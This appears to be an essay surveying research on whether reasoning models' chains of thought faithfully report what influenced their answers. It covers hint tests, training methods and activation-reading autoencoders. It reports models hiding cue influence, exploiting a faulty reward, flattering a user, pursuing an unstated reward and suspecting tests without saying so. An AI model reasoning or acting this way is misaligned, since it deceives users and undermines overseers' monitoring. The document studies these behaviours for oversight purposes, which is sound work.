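To test whether stated reasoning is complete, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they usually plant it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of these tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether reasoning influenced the answer by cutting Claude models' reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it. They found that its influence varied greatly from task to task.

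In a 2025 study, Anthropic added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length, then looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Further training on getting answers right raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

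Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. According to a judge model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of this variation.

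These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that newer models are more open, because DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may also have changed. The definition matters a lot. The judge model assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any characteristic phrase as acknowledgement, such as a mention of the professor, and used judge models only when it found none.

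| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the model followed the professor's opinion, its reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the model acknowledged relying on that opinion only about half the time. The judge's two lowest rates are for social pressure, the most common kind of influence in conversation. A tutoring model may be especially unlikely to write down that it repeated a hint because it gave the same one last week, or that it agreed with a pupil to be pleasant.

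Young also found that the hint appeared in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in their visible answers in only 28.6%, and interpreted the gap as suppression. However, the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to include an explanation. A counsellor wouldn't normally list reasons in a reply either.

Tests with misleading hints may overstate how complete a model's stated reasoning is in ordinary use. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a good counsellor's reply are helpful, and a model may leave them out of its reasoning because they seem unremarkable.

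*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with preferences from either a user or a software tool. Answers followed the preference 58% of the time when the user stated it openly, and 43% of the time when a tool only implied it. The faithfulness of the reasoning also varied with where the preference came from and how openly it was stated, so a model whose reasoning reports the influence of a user's stated wishes may report other influences less faithfully.

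A cue can make a model's reasoning less influential as well as less complete. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), at least one reasoning step affected the outcome in 58% of responses without a cue, but in only 15% with one. Apparently the cue often determined the answer before the model began reasoning.

Yet Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that influence and completeness do not always occur together. In some of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, thoughts that never mentioned the cue still led the model step by step towards the cued answer, so they were influential but incomplete. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, confidence in the cued answer was often high from the start and stayed flat even when the thought stated that the model was following the cue, so these thoughts identified the cause of the answer but contributed little to it.

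A model can also acknowledge a cue's influence without resisting it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes changing a model's internal activity to make it acknowledge cues more often. Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgement rate rose from 47% to 54%, but the model still used the cues about 70% of the time. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) reports that in models that process both images and text, acknowledgement can even rise along with the errors a cue causes.

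In all these experiments, the model gives a short answer that a program can compare with the cue. In tutoring, a similar test could change a detail that ought to be irrelevant, such as the pupil's name, and generate many replies to each version of the conversation, since replies also vary by chance. If the model gave away the answer more often with one name than with the other, and its thoughts never mentioned the name, the thoughts would be incomplete.

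### Making the reply depend on the thought

The training method in *SCOTT* directly targets the problem of separately learned skills. A large model writes a reason for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one. The small model learns to produce the first reason and the right answer as usual. It also learns to give the wrong answer when it receives the wrong reason, with no loss on the reason itself:

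L = − log p(z, y | x) − log p(y′ | x, z′)

Here z′ is the reason for the wrong answer y′, and a keyword marks which kind of example the model is given. The same question appears with two answers, so the question alone no longer predicts the answer and the model has to use the reason. The method made the small model's answers easier to predict from its reasons and left its accuracy about the same.

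This approach would suit dialogue well because there are often several good replies. A developer could write two training examples from the same pupil's mistake, both with reasonable replies. In one, the thought would be that the pupil guessed, and the reply would ask an easier question. In the other, the thought would be that the pupil made a slip, and the reply would ask about 6 times 9. But the method would only teach the model to follow its stated diagnosis more closely, and the thought might still leave out what led to that diagnosis.

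### Training models to name what influenced them

Other methods aim to make the stated reasoning complete. Turpin and colleagues proposed one, verbalization fine-tuning, in 2025. When a model's reasoning omits a cue that influenced its answer, a language model rewrites the reasoning to mention the cue, and the original model is trained on the rewritten version.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a related method for models that have learned to exploit a faulty reward. The model also trains on written descriptions of what the reward favours, such as responses by a particular AI system regardless of their quality. When a monitor read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, its score for detecting the exploit rose from 0.31 to 0.91 out of 1 with this training. The model still exploited the reward every time, so someone would have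 to act on what the monitor detected to correct the fault.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward thoughts from which another model can predict what the first model would do in a different situation. With planted cues, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue in it, such as the user's own opinion, and the same question without the cue.
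2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question with the thought and answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its thought to state what the cue did. It has up to ten attempts to produce a thought from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful thoughts more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

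Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the loss for a pair of examples is:

L = − R · log p(z⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(z⁻, y⁻ | x))

The plus signs mark the successful thought and its answer, and the minus signs mark the misleading ones. The weight R depends on whether the thought helped or hindered the simulator. The rewritten thoughts are after-the-fact rationales, but the researchers can check them against what the model does, because they have run it without the cue and know whether its answer changes. An annotator working from a counsellor's transcript can't test whether the counsellor would have replied differently.

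In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agrees with her and argues in its thought that the offence is minor. After training, it gives the same flattering answer, but a reader can now see the flattery in its thought. The model writes there that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it will adjust its answer to match her opinion.

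On a set of logic questions, the share of influential cues that the simulator could detect from the thoughts rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. In a direct comparison, the method gained 27 points on a score that combines detection and false alarms, while verbalization fine-tuning gained 5. Telling a model to reason faithfully was much less effective than training it to do so.

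The training carried over to new cues that also argued for an answer, but it barely helped with cues that argued against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. On those, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. When the researchers changed the question itself instead of adding a cue, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points. Part of that gain came from more predictable answers rather than better thoughts. Training on cues did not improve results on changed questions.

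The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence, but they show little sign of a general ability to report why they do things. Ordinary conversation mostly involves the harder kind of change, where the facts about the person differ.

*Position* (2026) outlines a version of this test that doesn't need planted cues. The researcher finds the factors cited as decisive in a thought, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the thought implies. If a tutoring model writes that it chose an easier question because the pupil's last three answers looked random, the researcher can replace them with three careful answers and see whether the model still chooses the easier question. This would expose reasons that have no effect, but it wouldn't find influences missing from the thought. The same check could serve as a training objective.

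Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can make it less informative, so the reward should depend on whether the reasoning predicts what the model does.

### Comparing thoughts with activations

A different approach is to look for unstated reasons inside the model. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic for translating them into English. One copy of the model receives an activation h and writes a description d. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

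L = E‖h − R(d)‖²

The second copy's reconstruction from a description, R(d), recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The reconstruction objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. They stay readable because both copies are first trained on summaries of text, and a penalty keeps the copy that writes them close to that style.

The method has revealed several reasons that models did not state. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a line of code in the background instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested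 that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and a separate method of tracing the calculation supported this.

The researchers also tested whether what the descriptions captured affected the model's behaviour. They edited a description to say that even numbers would earn a penalty, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a couplet worked about half the time.

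These methods could also help to find unstated motives in a model's ordinary work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of runs of an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never said so, and on 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark. The rate was under 1% in real conversations. In another experiment, an automated investigator tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

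The descriptions' main weakness is that their details are often false. In the couplet experiment, the descriptions referred to earlier lines that didn't exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specific claims, and gave more weight to claims that recurred across neighbouring words. They could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model intended.

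Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is the problem, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare this to unfaithful reasoning, since in both cases people treat text that training has attached to a process as a report on that process. They accept that the edited state affected the model's choice in the experiment with even numbers, but point out that the state could have represented the instructions rather than a belief about reward.

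In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this gap on one openly released autoencoder, using its reconstructing half in place of a human reader. It ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description that differed by a single false claim, it ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The false claims were about the conversation itself, so anyone could check them. False claims about a model's motives would probably be harder to distinguish from true ones.

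Such descriptions are therefore more useful for suggesting reasons a dialogue model left out than for confirming the ones it stated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can reveal traits the model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. If a counselling model's thought mentions only a client's low mood, but the descriptions repeatedly mention the client's gender, a developer can change the gender in the conversation and see whether the advice changes.
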